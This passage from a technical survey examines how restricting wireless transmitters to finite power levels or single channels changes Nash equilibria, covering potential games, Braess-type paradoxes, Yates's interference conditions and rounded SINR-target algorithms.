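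With ten players, an equilibrium rules out 20 moves to neighbouring levels. The test for M♮-concave functions involves 110 moves, the one for L♮-concave functions 2,046, and Miller's 59,048. It is easy to assume that single-coordinate moves suffice. As Ui notes, a published corollary by Altman and co-authors claimed this in 2000 for a class called multimodular functions, until Murota found a counterexample. (The claim does hold under a stronger condition on the potential, due to Ui, which a later section describes.)

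### More levels, more or fewer equilibria

A new level can remove an equilibrium by giving a player a profitable deviation. It can also create one by making a new profile available. In the example with two transmitters, both happen:

| Levels | Equilibria |
| --- | --- |
| {0, 4} | (4, 0), (0, 4) |
| {0, 2, 4} | (4, 0), (2, 2), (0, 4) |
| {0, 1, 2, 4} | (4, 0), (0, 4) |
| {0, 2, 3, 4} | (4, 0), (2, 2) |
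| {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} | (4, 0) |

The profile (4, 0) remains an equilibrium throughout. An equilibrium on the interval is always an equilibrium on a list that contains its powers, because the list only removes deviations. When the potential is concave on the interval, any profile midway between two equilibria is also an equilibrium. This can fail on a list, as the third row shows. On {0, 1, 2, 4}, the players can choose (2, 2), which is midway between the two equilibria, but player 2 gains by going from 2 to 1.

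For evenly spaced levels we can work out when the extra equilibria disappear. Let the step be $h$. A transmitter with price $c$ doesn't gain by going up a step if $\log\frac{T+h}{T}\le ch$, and it doesn't gain by going down a step if $\log\frac{T}{T-h}\ge ch$. Longer moves are no better, because the payoff is concave in its own power. Solving for $T$ gives the totals at which the transmitter is content:

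$$\frac{h}{e^{ch}-1}\ \le\ T\ \le\ \frac{h}{1-e^{-ch}} .$$

For small steps this is roughly the range within $h/2$ of the target $1/c$, which is 5 for one transmitter and 4 for the other. An equilibrium other than (4, 0) needs a total that lies in both transmitters' ranges and that the levels can produce. The ranges overlap only if the step is at least about 1, the gap between the targets.

| Levels | Step | $T$ for player 1 | $T$ for player 2 | Possible $T$ in both ranges | Equilibria |
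| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 3.26 to 7.26 | 2.33 to 6.33 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.07 to 6.07 | 3.08 to 5.08 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 4.36 to 5.70 | 3.37 to 4.70 | none | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.52 to 5.52 | 3.52 to 4.52 | none | 1 |

With more than five levels, the ranges no longer overlap and (4, 0) remains the only equilibrium.

If the prices are closer together, the extra equilibria survive with more power levels. With prices of 0.2 and 0.201, the targets are 5 and about 4.975. With up to 81 evenly spaced levels, every pair of powers that adds up to 4 is an equilibrium, so there are as many equilibria as levels. With 82 levels, only (4, 0) is left. The extra equilibria have a potential within 0.004 of the maximum, but the total payoff at (2, 2) is still far below that at (4, 0), as it was with equal prices.

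In Ui's example, no step is short enough to guarantee a unique equilibrium. The maximiser on the interval lies in the interior, and the potential, being quadratic, has the same shape around that point at every scale. Dividing $[0,1]$ into $k$ steps, where $k$ is one more than a multiple of 18 (19, 37, 55 and so on), puts the maximiser in the same position relative to the nearest levels as on {0, 1}. Each of these grids therefore also has two equilibria, one diagonal step apart. Their potentials differ by $1/(6k^2)$, which soon becomes negligible as $k$ grows. Some other grids, such as the one with five steps, have only one equilibrium.

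### Many players

Todd's firms have a unique equilibrium if they can produce any quantity. If they must produce whole numbers of units, the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of firms, but the firms' total output differs by at most one unit between equilibria.

In one of Todd's examples, the price is $5-Q$, where $Q$ is total output, and there are ten firms. The first three have costs of $q^2$, the next four $q+q^2$ and the last three $2q$. With continuous quantities, total output is 3.1 and the last three firms produce nothing. If quantities must be whole numbers, the equilibria are exactly the profiles in which three firms produce one unit each and the rest produce nothing. There are 120 of these, and in one of them the last three firms are the only producers.

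Todd shows that letting the price go negative leaves the equilibria unchanged and gives the game an exact potential. When three firms produce one unit each, the potential is 9 minus their total cost. The first unit costs 1 at each of the first three firms and 2 at the others, so the potential is 6 when the first three produce, and this is the only maximiser. It is 5 at 21 of the equilibria, 4 at 63 and 3 at 35. At the equilibria below 6, as with the transmitters, replacing a producing firm with a lower-cost idle one would raise the potential, but no single firm gains by starting or stopping.

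A firm's output can also be far from what it would be with continuous quantities. Todd proves that the difference is at most $n/2+1$ units for $n$ firms and gives examples where it is about $n/4$. *Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games* (2016) extends the comparison to firms that sell in several markets.

A wireless version appears in *Cognitive Radio Simultaneous Spectrum Access/ One-shot Game Modelling* (2012). Two radios each choose how many channels to use, and a radio with $c_i$ channels receives $c_i(10-c_1-c_2)-c_i$. The continuous game has one equilibrium, (3, 3). Restricting the choices to whole numbers gives three, (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2), with payoffs (6, 12), (9, 9) and (12, 6). The paper presents this as useful flexibility in choosing the number of channels, and describes (3, 3) as the most stable because it is also an equilibrium under other definitions.

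Another reason to single out (3, 3) is that the potential is 27 there and 26 at the other two equilibria, which depend on ties. At (2, 4), the first radio receives 6 whether it uses two channels or three. If it switches to three, the second radio gains by dropping from four to three, which leads to (3, 3).

### Where the players end up

On the interval, best responses taken in turn approach (4, 0) from any starting powers. On {0, 2, 4}, each transmitter's best response to the other's power of 0, 2 or 4 is 4, 2 or 0 respectively. The first to move therefore brings the total to 4, and the second keeps its starting power because that is already a best response. If both start at 0, they end at (4, 0) when transmitter 1 moves first and at (0, 4) when transmitter 2 does. If both start at 2, they stay there.

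With finite power levels, correlated and mixed equilibria can also put probability on profiles that don't maximise the potential. When the strategy sets are intervals and the potential is smooth and concave, every correlated equilibrium, and so every mixed one, puts probability only on maximisers. On {0, 4}, a mediator can toss a coin and announce either (4, 0) or (0, 4), and both players will follow the announcement. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which player 1 sends with probability 0.60 and player 2 with probability 0.79. Each is indifferent between sending and silence, so both expect a payoff of zero.

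Papers that prove uniqueness on an interval and then run the algorithm on a list of power levels can have this problem. *Approximating Nash Equilibrium Uniqueness of Power Control In Practical WSNs* derives uniqueness from a strictly concave potential on intervals, then uses levels 1 dB apart, where that proof doesn't apply. One sensor in its simulation settled at −1.25 dB with continuous power and at −3 dB on the list, although −1 dB was available. A second equilibrium on the list would explain the difference, but so might random variation in the packet counts the sensors use to estimate link quality.

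## Choosing one channel instead of dividing power among several

Many radios, including those in Wi-Fi networks, send on only one channel at a time, so their strategy is a choice of channel and their strategy set is finite. Perlaza and colleagues study the effect of this restriction by comparing two games in which several users (transmitters) send to one receiver over separate channels. In the divided-power game, each user spreads its power budget over the channels as it likes. In the single-channel game, each user puts its whole budget on one channel. A user's payoff in both games is its data rate, with no deduction for the power it uses.

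Both games have the multi-channel potential $P$ from the section on continuous power. Here logarithms are to base 2 and each bandwidth $b_s$ is a share of the total, so rates are in bits per second per hertz. If the gains come from a continuous distribution, the divided-power game almost surely has exactly one equilibrium, the maximiser of $P$. The single-channel game has at least one equilibrium but may have several, some of which may not maximise $P$.

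### Two users and two channels

Suppose two users each have a budget of 10, and the noise is 1 on both of two equally wide channels. User 1 has a gain of 2 on channel 1 and 1 on channel 2. User 2 has a gain of 1 on channel 1 and 2 on channel 2. The single-channel game has four profiles, with these potentials:

| | User 2 on channel 1 | User 2 on channel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User 1 on channel 1 | 2.48 | 4.39 |
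| User 1 on channel 2 | 3.46 | 2.48 |

Both ways of putting the users on separate channels are equilibria. Users on different channels don't interfere with each other, so the potential equals the total rate, which is 4.39 if each user has its better channel and 3.46 if each has its worse one. In the second case each user's rate is 1.73. If one user switches alone to its better channel, interference from the other user lowers its rate to 0.75. This worse equilibrium exists whenever the budget is at least 1, the noise level. With a smaller budget, the interference is too weak to keep the users on their worse channels.

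If the users can divide their power, the bad profile is no longer an equilibrium, because a user can gain by moving part of its power to another channel. Suppose the users start at that profile and take turns playing best responses.

| Mover | User 1's powers on channels 1 and 2 | User 2's powers on channels 1 and 2 | Potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 3.46 |
| User 1 | 2.75, 7.25 | 10, 0 | 3.54 |
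| User 2 | 2.75, 7.25 | 3.81, 6.19 | 3.87 |
| User 1 | 10, 0 | 3.81, 6.19 | 4.19 |
| User 2 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 4.39 |

After four moves each user has all its power on its better channel. This allocation is the only equilibrium of the divided-power game, since the potential is concave and the users' gain ratios differ. In this example, restricting each user to one channel cannot raise the total rate, and it lowers the rate by 21% if the users end up at the bad equilibrium.

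### Finding and counting the equilibria

Perlaza and colleagues find the equilibria of the single-channel game with a graph. Each point is a profile, and an arrow joins any two profiles that differ only in one user's channel, pointing to the one with the higher potential. The equilibria are the points that no arrow leaves. In the example above, the graph is a square whose four arrows all point to the two corners where the users are on different channels.

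With $K$ users and $S$ channels, the graph has $S^K$ points, each with $K(S-1)$ neighbours. Drawing the arrows requires knowing every user's gain on every channel, so the method is a tool for analysis, but the radios couldn't run it themselves.

They also give an upper bound on the number $L$ of equilibria that holds without knowledge of the gains:

$$L\le1+(S-1)\sum_{i}\binom Ki,$$

where $i$ runs over the even numbers from 2 to $K$. The argument starts from the fact that, with randomly drawn gains, two neighbouring profiles almost surely have different potentials. They can't both be equilibria, so any two equilibria differ in the channels of at least two users. Perlaza and colleagues then take one equilibrium and allow at most $S-1$ others for each group of two users, four users and so on.

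The bound on the number of equilibria is 2 for two users and two channels, which the example reaches. For three users, it is 4 with two channels and 7 with three, but a million random draws produced at most 3 and 6. In the 2013 journal version of the study, Perlaza and colleagues explain why two channels give 3 rather than 4. Four profiles could be equilibria together only if one of them had all three users on the same channel. If that profile is an equilibrium, each user prefers this channel with two rivals on it to the other channel empty. In each of the other three profiles, one user is on this channel and two share the other. Either of those two would rather switch, so these profiles can't be equilibria.

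The bound is wrong for larger networks. With four users, four channels and high power, any profile that gives each user its own channel is an equilibrium, because moving to an occupied channel means heavy interference. There are 24 such profiles, which exceeds the bound of 22. The count includes only equilibria that differ in the channels of an even number of users, but two equilibria can differ in the channels of exactly three, for instance when three users rotate their channels among themselves.

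A safe upper bound on the number of equilibria is $S^{K-1}$. Once all users but one have chosen, the last almost surely has a single best channel, so each combination of the others' choices belongs to at most one equilibrium. This bound agrees with the published one for two users or two channels, and gives 64 for four users and four channels. Perlaza and colleagues conclude from their bound that the fraction of profiles that are equilibria tends to zero as the number of users grows, if there are at least three channels. The safe bound implies only that this fraction is at most $1/S$.

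### Fewer options and a higher total rate

Restricting each user to one channel can also raise the total rate. For example, with the same noise and power budgets, suppose user 1 has gains of 1 and 0.5 on the two channels and user 2 has a gain of 2 on both.

| Equilibrium | User 1's rate | User 2's rate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divided power | 0.71 | 2.27 | 2.98 |
| User 1 on channel 1, user 2 on channel 2 | 1.73 | 2.20 | 3.93 |
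| User 1 on channel 2, user 2 on channel 1 | 1.29 | 2.20 | 3.49 |

When the users can divide their power, at equilibrium user 1 puts everything on channel 1, and user 2 puts 7.5 on channel 2 and 2.5 on channel 1. Compared with using only channel 2, dividing its power raises user 2's payoff by only 0.07 and lowers user 1's by 1.02. User 2 does it anyway because its payoff doesn't include user 1's loss. In the single-channel game, users can't divide their power, and both equilibria have a higher total payoff than the divided-power equilibrium.

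Results of this kind are named after a road-traffic paradox that Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Altman, Kamble and Kameda recall in *A Braess Type Paradox in Power Control Over Interference Channels* that in the original version, a new route makes every driver worse off at equilibrium. Perlaza and colleagues note that wireless researchers have more recently also used the name when extra options lower the users' total rate, and their own result is of this kind. Individual users can still lose from the restriction, as user 2 does here.

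The paradox depends on the receiver treating other users' signals as noise. With successive interference cancellation, the highest total rate would equal the potential, up to a constant. The potential is 4.00 at the divided-power equilibrium and 3.93 at the better single-channel one, so dividing power would be slightly better. But each user would have to set its rate according to its place in the decoding order, and Perlaza and colleagues consider that this requires too much signalling for many decentralised networks.

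### What the proof covers

The proof is for two users and two channels, with equal budgets, noise and bandwidths. At very low power, interference hardly matters, and the single-channel and divided-power games have the same single equilibrium, with each user on its better channel. At high enough power, both ways of putting the users on separate channels are equilibria of the single-channel game, and at least one has a total rate no lower than the divided-power equilibrium.

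The types of divided-power equilibrium that Perlaza and colleagues list show when the difference is strict. If one user has the higher gain on both channels, like user 2 in the second example, it spreads its power over both. On the shared channel, signal and interference grow together, so the rates there level off as power rises. Each doubling of power then adds about half a bit to the total, compared with about one bit when the users are on separate channels. Both single-channel equilibria therefore have a higher total rate, and the gap grows without limit.

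If each user is the stronger one on a different channel, as in the first example, the divided-power equilibrium puts the users on separate channels and coincides with the better of the two single-channel equilibria. With independent gains from the same continuous distribution, each case occurs half the time. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies only to the better equilibrium, and nothing in the game leads the users to it.

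The journal version also considers the price of anarchy, which is the highest achievable total rate divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. It states that this ratio goes to infinity as power increases in the single-channel game, and in the divided-power game whenever the users share a channel. The claim is wrong because it treats a growing difference between the two totals as a growing ratio. In the second example, the ratio tends to 2 for divided power and to 1 for single channels.

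The introduction to the journal version describes the paradox as proved for all channel gains, but the proof covers only very low and very high power. At intermediate power, the claim can fail. Suppose the noise and both power budgets are 1, user 1 has gains of 1 on channel 1 and 0.01 on channel 2, and user 2 has gains of 1 and 0.4. In the single-channel game, user 1 always takes channel 1. User 2 gets a rate of 0.29 by sharing it and 0.24 on channel 2, so both use channel 1, and the total rate is 0.585. If user 2 can divide its power, it moves a quarter to channel 2. This raises its own rate and reduces the interference for user 1, so the total rises to 0.625.

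### More users

For larger networks, Perlaza and colleagues rely on simulations, and the journal version calls the general result a conjecture. With at least as many users as channels, the single-channel game had the higher total rate. Its advantage grew with power but nearly disappeared above about two users per channel. With fewer users than channels, dividing power was better, because some channels stay empty when each user is limited to one.

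When the number of users is very large, each has a negligible effect on the rest, and the potential is a concave function of the share of users on each channel. If the gains follow the same distribution on every channel, the potential is highest when the number of users on each channel is proportional to its bandwidth. A simulation with 60 users and six channels closely matched this prediction.

### A separate receiver for each user

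Rose, Perlaza and Debbah (2011), in *On the Nash Equilibria in Decentralized Parallel Interference Channels*, make the same comparison for two users who each have their own receiver. Such games generally have no exact potential, but they prove case by case that the single-channel game still always has a pure equilibrium. It has at most two equilibria, while the divided-power game almost surely has one or three.

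Suppose, for example, that each user has a power budget of 10, noise of 1 and a gain of 1 to its own receiver on both channels. If the gains to the other receiver are 2, the divided-power game has three equilibria. In two of them, the users are on different channels and the total rate is 3.46. In the third, both users split their power evenly and the total rate is 1.08. The single-channel game has only the first two equilibria. If the gains to the other receiver are ½, the even split is the only equilibrium of the divided-power game, with a total rate of 2.56, while separate channels would still give 3.46.

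Rose and colleagues simulated a million draws of the gains. On average, the best single-channel equilibrium had a higher total rate than the best divided-power equilibrium, and the same was true of the worst equilibria. These averages don't rule out individual cases in which restricting power to one channel lowers the total rate. Multiple equilibria became more common in both games as power increased.

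### Several power levels on a collision channel

Giving users more power levels to choose from can also do harm. Menache and Shimkin (2008), in *Noncooperative Power Control and Transmission Scheduling in Wireless Collision Channels*, study users who share one channel on which simultaneous transmissions all fail. Each user tries to reach a required average data rate with as little power as possible. In each time slot, it observes the quality of its own channel and decides whether to send and at which power level. If the game has several equilibria, one of them uses the least power for every user, and best responses lead to it if the users start from low transmission probabilities.

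The examples have two identical users. For required rates between 0.78 and 0.92, the users need more power at their best equilibrium when they can choose among power levels of 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 15 than when 2 is the only level. In a second comparison, a single level of 8 supports a higher maximum rate than the full set of six. Both single levels are in the full set, so the users could have chosen them there too.

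Adding lower power levels doesn't help the users, because it leads them to send more often and collide more. The rate in a slot is $\log(1+xQ)$, where $x$ is the channel quality, $Q$ is the power and the noise is 1. The first unit of power in a slot with quality 5 brings a rate of 1.79, while raising the power from 1 to 2 in the best slots, with quality 200, adds only 0.69. A user that needs more data therefore starts sending in mediocre slots before it raises its power in good ones. Slots with quality 5 or better make up 45% of the total, so two such users often collide, and each then has to send still more often to make up for the losses. With 8 as the only level, a user gets more data through in each successful slot and can leave the channel free more often. Menache and Shimkin suggest that network managers choose the available power levels with this effect in mind.

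## Rounding a continuous power-control algorithm

The equilibria so far have come from potentials or convexity, but many power-control algorithms rest on a different argument. A voice call needs a certain SINR and gains little from more, so each user repeatedly sets the lowest power that reaches a target SINR. A fixed point is a set of powers that this rule leaves unchanged. With continuous powers there is at most one fixed point, and if it exists, the powers converge to it from any start. When powers are restricted to a finite list of levels, there may be several fixed points, and the powers may not settle at any of them.

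### Aiming for a target SINR

Let $\Gamma_i$ be user $i$'s target. Given the other users' powers, the lowest power that reaches it is

$$I_i(p)=\frac{\Gamma_i}{g_{ii}}\Big(n_i+\sum_{j\ne i}g_{ij}\,p_j\Big),$$

and the user's next power is $I_i(p)$. Foschini and Miljanic proposed this rule in 1993, as Leung, Sung and colleagues (2004), in *Convergence Theorem for a General Class of Power-Control Algorithms*, recount. A user doesn't need to know any gains or anyone else's power, because $I_i(p)$ is its current power times its target, divided by its current SINR. A phone with half its target SINR doubles its power.

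Two users can both meet their targets only if $\Gamma_1\Gamma_2\,g_{12}g_{21}<g_{11}g_{22}$. Otherwise each user keeps raising its power in response to the other, and the powers grow without limit.

We can also treat this as a game where each user's payoff is minus its own power and each user may only choose powers that meet its target. Minus the total power is then an exact potential. But the powers a user may choose depend on the others' choices, as with the two players who shared a limit on $x_1+x_2$, so the theorems about maximisers don't apply and we need another argument for uniqueness.

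### Yates's three conditions

Yates (1995), in *A framework for uplink power control in cellular radio systems*, found that three properties of $I$ are enough. An inequality between two power vectors means that the inequality holds for every user.

- Positivity: $I(p)>0$.
- Monotonicity: if $p\ge q$, then $I(p)\ge I(q)$.
- Scalability: $\alpha I(p)>I(\alpha p)$ for every $\alpha>1$.

The formula above satisfies all three conditions. It is scalable because raising everyone's power by 10% raises the interference by 10% but leaves the noise unchanged, so each user needs less than 10% more power. Leung and colleagues point out that positivity follows from the other two, since $\alpha I(p)>I(\alpha p)\ge I(p)$.

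Scalability gives uniqueness. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are different fixed points, named so that at least one user has more power at $q$. Let $\alpha>1$ be the largest of the ratios $q_i/p_i$, and let $i$ be a user with that ratio. Then $q\le\alpha p$, and

$$q_i=I_i(q)\le I_i(\alpha p)<\alpha I_i(p)=\alpha p_i=q_i,$$

which is impossible. The first inequality is monotonicity and the second is scalability.

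The same two steps show that the updates converge if a fixed point exists. Let the distance between two different vectors of positive powers be the largest difference in decibels for any user. If $\alpha$ is the smallest number such that each vector is at most $\alpha$ times the other, then after an update each is less than $\alpha$ times the other, so the distance has shrunk. *Contractive Interference Functions and Rates of Convergence of Distributed Power Control Laws* (Feyzmahdavian, Johansson and Charalambous, 2012) uses this to explain why the powers approach the fixed point from any start. The function $I(p)=2p+1$ meets all three conditions but has no positive fixed point, and its updates grow forever. A fixed point exists if some powers $p$ meet every target, that is, if $p\ge I(p)$.

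From such a $p$, updates can only lower the powers, which converge to the fixed point. No solution that meets all the targets therefore gives any user less power than the fixed point does, so the fixed point also minimises the total power. Yates shows that the conditions still hold if users have maximum powers, and if each phone can move to the base station where it needs the least power. He also proves convergence when users update at different times and with outdated measurements.

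The three conditions do not bound how fast the algorithm converges. In one of Feyzmahdavian and colleagues' examples, a single user with $I(p)=4/(1+e^{2-p})$ has the fixed point 2, but the error shrinks so slowly near that point that the power takes about 600 updates to come within 0.1 of it. For the target-SINR rule, they confirm that the error shrinks by a constant factor per update whenever the targets are achievable. If the measurements are up to $D$ updates old, their bound on the convergence time grows by a factor of $D+1$.

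*Energy Efficiency Maximization for Integrated Sensing and Communication in IoT C-RAN* (2026) checks each of Yates's conditions to prove that a power update for a network that both communicates and senses has a unique fixed point.

### What rounding keeps and what it removes

Suppose the users have a finite list of power levels, and each rounds the power it needs up to the next available level, or takes the top level if none is high enough. Rounding preserves order, so the rounded update is still monotone and therefore has a fixed point.

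Suppose every user starts at the lowest power level. The first update can't lower anyone's power, so by monotonicity no later update can either. Since there are finitely many power levels, the powers eventually stop rising, at a fixed point. They start at or below any fixed point $q$, and monotonicity keeps them from rising above it because the update leaves $q$ unchanged. They therefore reach the smallest fixed point, which gives every user the least power. Similarly, if every user starts at the highest level, the powers fall to the largest fixed point.

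Rounding breaks scalability. A small increase in everyone's power can lift the power a user needs just past a level, and that user then goes up a whole step. If the power levels are evenly spaced in decibels, two profiles that differ by at most $k$ steps for every user still differ by at most $k$ steps after a rounded update. This property is weaker than scalability because the distance between the profiles need not shrink, so the rounded update can have two fixed points.

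### Two users with two levels

Andersin, Rosberg and Zander published a counterexample in 1998 with two users and the levels 0.5 and 1. It can be reproduced with both own gains equal to 1, both cross gains ¼, noise 0.1 and both targets 2. Each user then needs power $0.2+0.5p$, where $p$ is the other's power. With continuous powers, the only fixed point is 0.4 for both, since $0.2+0.5\times0.4=0.4$.

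| Current powers | Powers needed | Rounded up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 1) | (0.7, 0.45) | (1, 0.5) |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.45, 0.7) | (0.5, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) | (1, 1) |

The profiles (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) are both fixed points. The uniqueness proof, where they give $\alpha=2$, fails because doubling both users' power from 0.5 exactly doubles the power each needs after rounding, and scalability requires it to less than double. Both users transmit at twice the power at (1, 1) as at (0.5, 0.5), but a user that lowers its power alone from (1, 1) has an SINR of 1.43 and misses its target.

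If the users start at (0.5, 1) and update at the same time, they swap levels in every round, which is the familiar cycle of simultaneous best responses. With continuous powers, the users instead converge to (0.4, 0.4). From the same start, the powers go to (0.7, 0.45), (0.425, 0.55) and (0.475, 0.4125), and the distance to 0.4 halves each time.

The cycle stops if the users update one at a time. From (0.5, 1), if user 1 moves first, it raises its power to 1 and the users stay at (1, 1). If user 2 moves first, it lowers its power to 0.5 and they stay at (0.5, 0.5). With two users, taking turns always prevents cycles, because each user's power can then only rise or only fall over time.

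With three users, the updates can cycle. In the ring from the earlier example, each receiver picks up interference only from the next transmitter. If each user needs $0.2+0.5p$, where $p$ is the next user's power, then on the levels 0.5 and 1 each user copies the next one. If they update in the order 1, 2, 3 and start at (0.5, 1, 0.5), the first round takes them to (1, 0.5, 1) and the second takes them back. In the order 3, 2, 1, they all copy user 1 and stop after one round. Updates in random order eventually stop with probability 1, for any number of users, because a fixed point can be reached from any profile. The users who need more power can go up one at a time until nobody needs more, and then those with too much can come down one at a time to a fixed point.

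A finer list doesn't make the fixed point of the two-user example unique. Both users can rest at a level $p$ if the power they need, $0.2+0.5p$, is at most $p$ and above the next level down. On a list spaced evenly in watts with step $h$, this means $0.4\le p<0.4+2h$, so exactly two levels fit. On a list spaced evenly in decibels, the range is always slightly wider than two steps, so at least two levels fit. With 1 dB steps counted from a power of 1, the users can rest at 0.50 or 0.63. The swapping cycle also persists, but with these levels the user at 0.50 is only about 3% short of its target SINR, compared with 29% for the user at 0.5 in the original cycle.

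### Convergence to an envelope

Rounded updates may never settle, but Andersin, Rosberg and Zander proved that the powers converge to an envelope. One form of this result follows from monotonicity. Any starting profile lies between the profile with every user at the lowest level and the one with every user at the highest. After each round of simultaneous updates, the powers still lie between those reached from these two profiles. The updates from these two profiles reach the smallest and largest fixed points after finitely many rounds, and from then on every user's power stays between its values at those two points.

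If the two are the same, the users settle there even when they update simultaneously. So on a list, rounding up can only produce a cycle if there are several fixed points. (This is special to target-SINR control, where a user wants more power when the others use more. The ring with priced power has the opposite feature, and it could cycle without having any equilibrium.)

When the levels are a fixed number of decibels apart, each user's SINR at a fixed point is at least its target and less than one step above it, unless the user is at the lowest or highest level. The powers therefore lie between the continuous solutions for the original targets and for targets one step higher. In the two-user example with 1 dB steps, this envelope runs from 0.4 to 0.68.

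If users can reach their targets but not targets one step higher, the range has no upper end except the top of the list. This happened with the levels 0.5 and 1, which are about 3 dB apart. Doubling the target from 2 to 4 would put it out of reach, so if the list continued with 2, 4 and 8, both users could also rest at any of those levels.

### Terminals joining a network

Bacci and colleagues' 2013 study of terminals trying to join a network shows how quickly equilibria can multiply when powers are discrete. A terminal's payoff is the probability $f(\gamma)$ that the base station detects it, divided by its power $p$. Its SINR is $\gamma=\nu p$, where $\nu$ depends only on the other terminals, so the payoff equals $\nu f(\gamma)/\gamma$. The best $\gamma$ is therefore the same whatever the others do, and with continuous powers each terminal aims for a fixed target of 7.09 dB. Rational players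 with this payoff thus follow the target-SINR rule, and by Yates's argument they have only one equilibrium.

When terminals must choose from a list of power levels, each takes the level with the highest payoff, which may be just above or just below the target. Bacci and colleagues simulated random networks with levels 1 dB apart and counted the equilibria by exhaustive search. In their model, $K$ terminals can all have the same SINR only if that SINR is below $36/(K-1)$. The third column gives this limit in decibels.

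| Terminals | Average number of equilibria | Highest common SINR | Room above the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 | 15.6 dB | 8.5 dB |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.6 dB | 5.5 dB |
| 4 | 1.2 | 10.8 dB | 3.7 dB |
| 5 | 1.3 | 9.5 dB | 2.5 dB |
| 6 | 1.7 | 8.6 dB | 1.5 dB |
| 7 | 2.7 | 7.8 dB | 0.7 dB |
| 8 | 20.9 | 7.1 dB | 0.02 dB |

The jump occurs at eight terminals, where the target SINR is barely achievable. Interference there is so much stronger than the noise that if all eight terminals raise their power by 1 dB, each SINR changes by only about 0.1%. So if one set of levels is an equilibrium, the set one step higher often is too, and so on up to the power limit. With two terminals, the same increase would raise both SINRs by about 21%, and each terminal would gain by lowering its power again.

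Bacci and colleagues' proof that the lowest-power equilibrium has the highest total payoff also shows that no terminal prefers another equilibrium. Suppose a terminal at the lowest-power equilibrium switched alone to its power at another equilibrium. Its rivals would be using less power than at that other equilibrium, so its payoff would be at least as high as it is there. But a terminal can't gain by switching alone from an equilibrium, so its payoff before the switch was already at least that high.

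The terminals reach this lowest equilibrium if they all start at minimum power and play best responses, because a terminal's best power level never falls when the others raise theirs. With more than six terminals, this equilibrium is better than the continuous one, which Bacci and colleagues call a Braess-type paradox.

That advantage disappeared in operation. In the algorithm, the base station sends each terminal an estimate of its SINR, and a terminal stops as soon as the base station has detected it. Most terminals stop long before the best responses settle, and until they stop, the powers chosen from the list and from the interval are nearly the same. The discrete algorithm used about as much power as the continuous one, even when the estimates had only three bits.

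In Bacci, Sanguinetti and Luise's lecture example, the finite and continuous versions differ in their payoffs as well as their sets of powers. We can keep the payoff (data delivered per joule), gains and maximum power of the continuous version in their note, but allow only silence and full power. A silent transmitter delivers nothing, so sending is always better, and the only equilibrium has both at full power. About 76% of transmitter 1's data and nearly all of transmitter 2's then get through, so both can succeed without a continuous range of powers.

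### Algorithms for a list of levels

In *Distributed Power Control Algorithms for Wireless Networks*, Wu and Bertsekas (2001) look for the levels with the least total power that give every phone an acceptable signal. The number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of phones, but there is no need to search them all. If everyone starts at the lowest level and rounds up, the powers stop at the smallest fixed point, which has the least power of any profile that meets all the targets. At least one phone goes up a level in each round until the powers stop changing, so ten phones with fifteen levels need at most 140 rounds. If a phone ends at the top level and still misses its target, no profile meets all the targets. Wu and Bertsekas solve a more general problem with distributed algorithms, in a number of iterations that is polynomial in the numbers of phones and levels.

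Starting everyone at the lowest level is harder when calls are already under way. Leung and colleagues look for a rule that converges from any start, and first show that rounding to the nearest level can fail to converge. In their two-user example, the power each user needs fits the formula $0.9+0.9p$, where $p$ is the other user's power, and the continuous solution is 9 for both. From (2.25, 36), the users need 33.3 and 2.925, which round to 36 and 2.25, so they swap powers in every round. One user's SINR is always about 0.06 and the other's about 11, while the target is 0.9.

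Their rule rounds towards the user's current power. A user that needs more power goes to the highest level that doesn't exceed its need, and a user that needs less goes to the lowest level that still covers it. On the levels 2.25, 4.5, 9, 18 and 36, the users in the example go from (2.25, 36) to (18, 4.5) and then to (9, 9), where they stay. In the example with levels 0.5 and 1, the users go from (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and stay there.

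Leung and colleagues prove that the rule converges if the targets are achievable, even when the users update at different times with outdated measurements. The final powers are still not unique and depend on the starting powers and the timing of the updates. A user may also stop with an SINR up to one step below its target, because it raises its power only when the next level would not exceed the power it needs. An operator could compensate by setting the targets one step higher, if those are also achievable. Leung and colleagues also warn that, with maximum powers, a user can end up at its limit and still fall short of its target, even when some profile within the limits would satisfy everyone.

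An earlier rule in *A Distributed Fixed-Step Power Control Algorithm with Quantization and Active Link Quality* (Sung and Wong, 1999) needs even less information. A user raises its power by one step if its SINR is more than a step below the target, lowers it by one step if its SINR is more than a step above, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The band in which power stays unchanged lets users settle. Leung and colleagues' convergence argument requires this band to be at least two steps wide, as it is here. An IS-95 phone has no such band, because the base station always tells it to go either up or down, so it keeps moving around its target. If powers have no upper limit, Sung and Wong guarantee that admitting a new user never disconnects an existing one. With a limit, their simulations showed that an overloaded system was more likely to block a new call than to drop an old one.

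Xing and Chandramouli (2008), in *Stochastic Learning Solution for Distributed Discrete Power Control Game in Wireless Data*, also start from the observation that discretising a continuous algorithm guarantees neither convergence nor uniqueness. They let users choose power levels at random and learn from the resulting payoffs. They approximate the learning process by a differential equation and prove that it converges to a stable Nash equilibrium. Random choices break up cycles that depend on everyone updating simultaneously, but they don't determine which equilibrium the users reach when there are several. Xing and Chandramouli also study when a game has more than one stable equilibrium, and when it has only mixed equilibria, in which case the users would have to keep randomising their power.

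## Ways to recover the continuous guarantees

On a finite list of power levels, an equilibrium can have a potential below the maximum. Some potentials rule this out. For others, closely spaced levels keep the gap small, and a suitable random rule for choosing levels keeps the players at the maximiser most of the time. Starting everyone at minimum power worked for target-SINR control, but it isn't enough when there is a penalty for using power.

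### The larger midpoint property

Concavity on an interval compares a function's values at two points with its values between them, and Ui found a version of this for ordered lists of levels. With each player's levels numbered in order, the distance between two profiles is the number of single-level steps from one to the other. The midpoints of two profiles at distance 2 are the profiles one step from both. If only one player's level differs, the single midpoint has that player at the level in between. If two players' levels differ by one each, the profiles are opposite corners of a square, and the midpoints are the other two corners.

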